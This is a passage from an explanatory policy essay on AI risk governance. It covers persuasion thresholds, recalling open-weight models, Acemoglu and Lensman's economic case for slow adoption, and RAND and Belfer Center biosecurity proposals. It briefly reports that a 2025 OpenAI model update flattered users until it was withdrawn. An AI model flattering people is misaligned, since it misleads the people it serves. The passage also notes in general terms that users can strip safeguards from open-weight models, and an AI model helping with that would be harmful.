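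Companies have also disagreed about whether to track persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking it under its safety framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. Setting such a threshold is difficult because the best models are very persuasive to people who agree to talk to them but seem to have had little effect on anyone else. A sensible test would measure both how many people a model can reach and how much it persuades them. Emotional dependence fits neither set of rules well, and in the United States the statutes on companion chatbots are the main rules that cover it.

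### Models that nobody can recall

The Commerce Department could make Fable 5 unavailable because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody has that power over an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that users can also remove such a model's built-in safeguards, and that current rules aren't equipped to deal with this.

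Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help, but only if they are applied at the right points. American rules also have limited influence over Chinese companies that publish their own models.

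For an open-weight model, the "then" part of an if-then rule has to take effect before release. Marshall and colleagues suggest leaving the most dangerous topics out of the training data. Those topics make up a tiny fraction of biology, so the loss to ordinary science should be small. A company could also offer a model through its own servers for several months first, much as OpenAI spaced out its releases of GPT-2, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened.

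Open weights weaken the case for expensive safeguards on closed models, because a determined person can use an open model instead. But a filter on the best closed model delays access to its abilities by some months, which gives governments time to improve DNA screening and other defences. Whether the filter is worth the inconvenience depends largely on whether governments make those improvements.

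### An economic case for going slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly a society should adopt a technology that makes it richer but might turn out to have terrible uses. Their economic model rests on these assumptions:

- Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen. Each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming.
- If the disaster does happen, some sectors of the economy that use the technology won't be able to stop.
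- A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it.
- Society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology.
- The disaster costs more than the technology produces. (Acemoglu and Lensman also examine smaller disasters separately.)

A sector should adopt the technology when

extra output now > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to stop × value of all future losses

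In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop. If 30 years pass without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls from 20% to about 5%. The best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors, go slowly for decades and then speed up. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

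Their most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology should usually spread more slowly if a disaster would be very damaging. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. If the new one improves by 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

This result comes from how the model values future losses. It discounts them by 4% a year, so a loss next year counts slightly less than the same loss today. But the damage grows along with the technology. At 2.6% growth, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year is worth 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about $71 today. At 3.8% growth, it is worth 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038), or $500. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits' value in later years, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them.

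Being unable to stop using a technology matters almost as much. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, if half of sectors would be unable to stop, about 29% of all sectors use the slower-growing technology after 30 years. If every sector would be unable to stop, the share falls to about 7%. This gives some support to extra caution about open-weight models, whose release nobody can reverse.

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that unregulated companies would adopt the technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage, and may also adopt it in the wrong order. Their example is disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A single tax on all uses can slow adoption but can't correct the order, so they suggest taxes that vary by sector, or a ban on the most dangerous uses until the technology has proved fairly safe.

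Joshua Gans challenges the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He argues that if society discovers harms by using AI, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals them sooner, especially if people can stop using AI. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach society more and that faster adoption can be best if rules prevent misuse.

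Each side seems right about different harms. OpenAI found out how flattering its 2025 update was largely by releasing it, and withdrew it within days. Gans describes this kind of learning, but nobody should learn about biological weapons that way. Slow adoption across the economy wouldn't help much against those weapons either, because a terrorist needs only one account. The part of Acemoglu and Lensman's advice that best fits biology is the ban on the most dangerous uses, which resembles giving certain abilities only to vetted scientists.

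Their figures of 40 and 60 years shouldn't be taken as forecasts. They chose the 20% by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, and warn that the true values are hugely uncertain. The model also excludes growth faster than the discount rate, so it is of little use for analyzing AI that transforms the economy within a few years.

### Proposals from RAND and the Belfer Center

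Most company thresholds apply to general-purpose models such as Claude. Scientists also use *biological AI tools*, which are trained on data such as protein and DNA sequences and help design new molecules. Many come from universities, which often publish them openly and don't have safety staff like an AI company's.

In RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Berke, Haydon and colleagues (December 2026) propose if-then rules that match particular hazardous abilities with policy responses, including preparations that officials can make before a tool has the ability. They argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in what these tools can do. Participants in an earlier workshop strongly supported the if-then approach, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. Raj Panjabi, formerly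 the top biosecurity official at the White House, also wants clear triggers for action before a crisis (Panjabi, 2026, *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*).

Thresholds suit these tools fairly well, because a tool with one narrow purpose should be easier to test than a chatbot that can discuss anything. Enforcing the thresholds will be harder, because a government can contact the few companies that make leading chatbots but may not know when a university laboratory publishes a new tool.

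RAND published a broader plan in August, with nine measures covering data, materials, detection and deterrence. Steph Guerra, its lead author, said in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. Guerra favours large new projects to produce biological data, but would give only legitimate scientists access to the most easily misused datasets. The plan also treats preparation for epidemics as a deterrent, since an attacker has less to gain if a country can contain the disease.

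Owens notes that restricting data would slow some research, because open data has helped biologists enormously. Preparing for epidemics does not have this drawback. It would save lives in a natural outbreak even if no terrorist ever used AI, so governments can justify paying for it without settling any argument about chatbots.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October, makes nine predictions about how such an attack might happen, so that people can check them later. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, explained two of the group's expectations in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The group defines a major event as one causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which closely matches the definition in SB 53. They expect the attack to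 involve biology, chemistry or hacking, the dangers that companies and government institutes already test for, and the model to be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards.

That last prediction rules out only a closed model with good safeguards, and after an attack few people would call the safeguards good. If outsiders graded every leading model's safeguards beforehand, the prediction would be easier to check. SecureBio already does part of this for biology through its regular testing.
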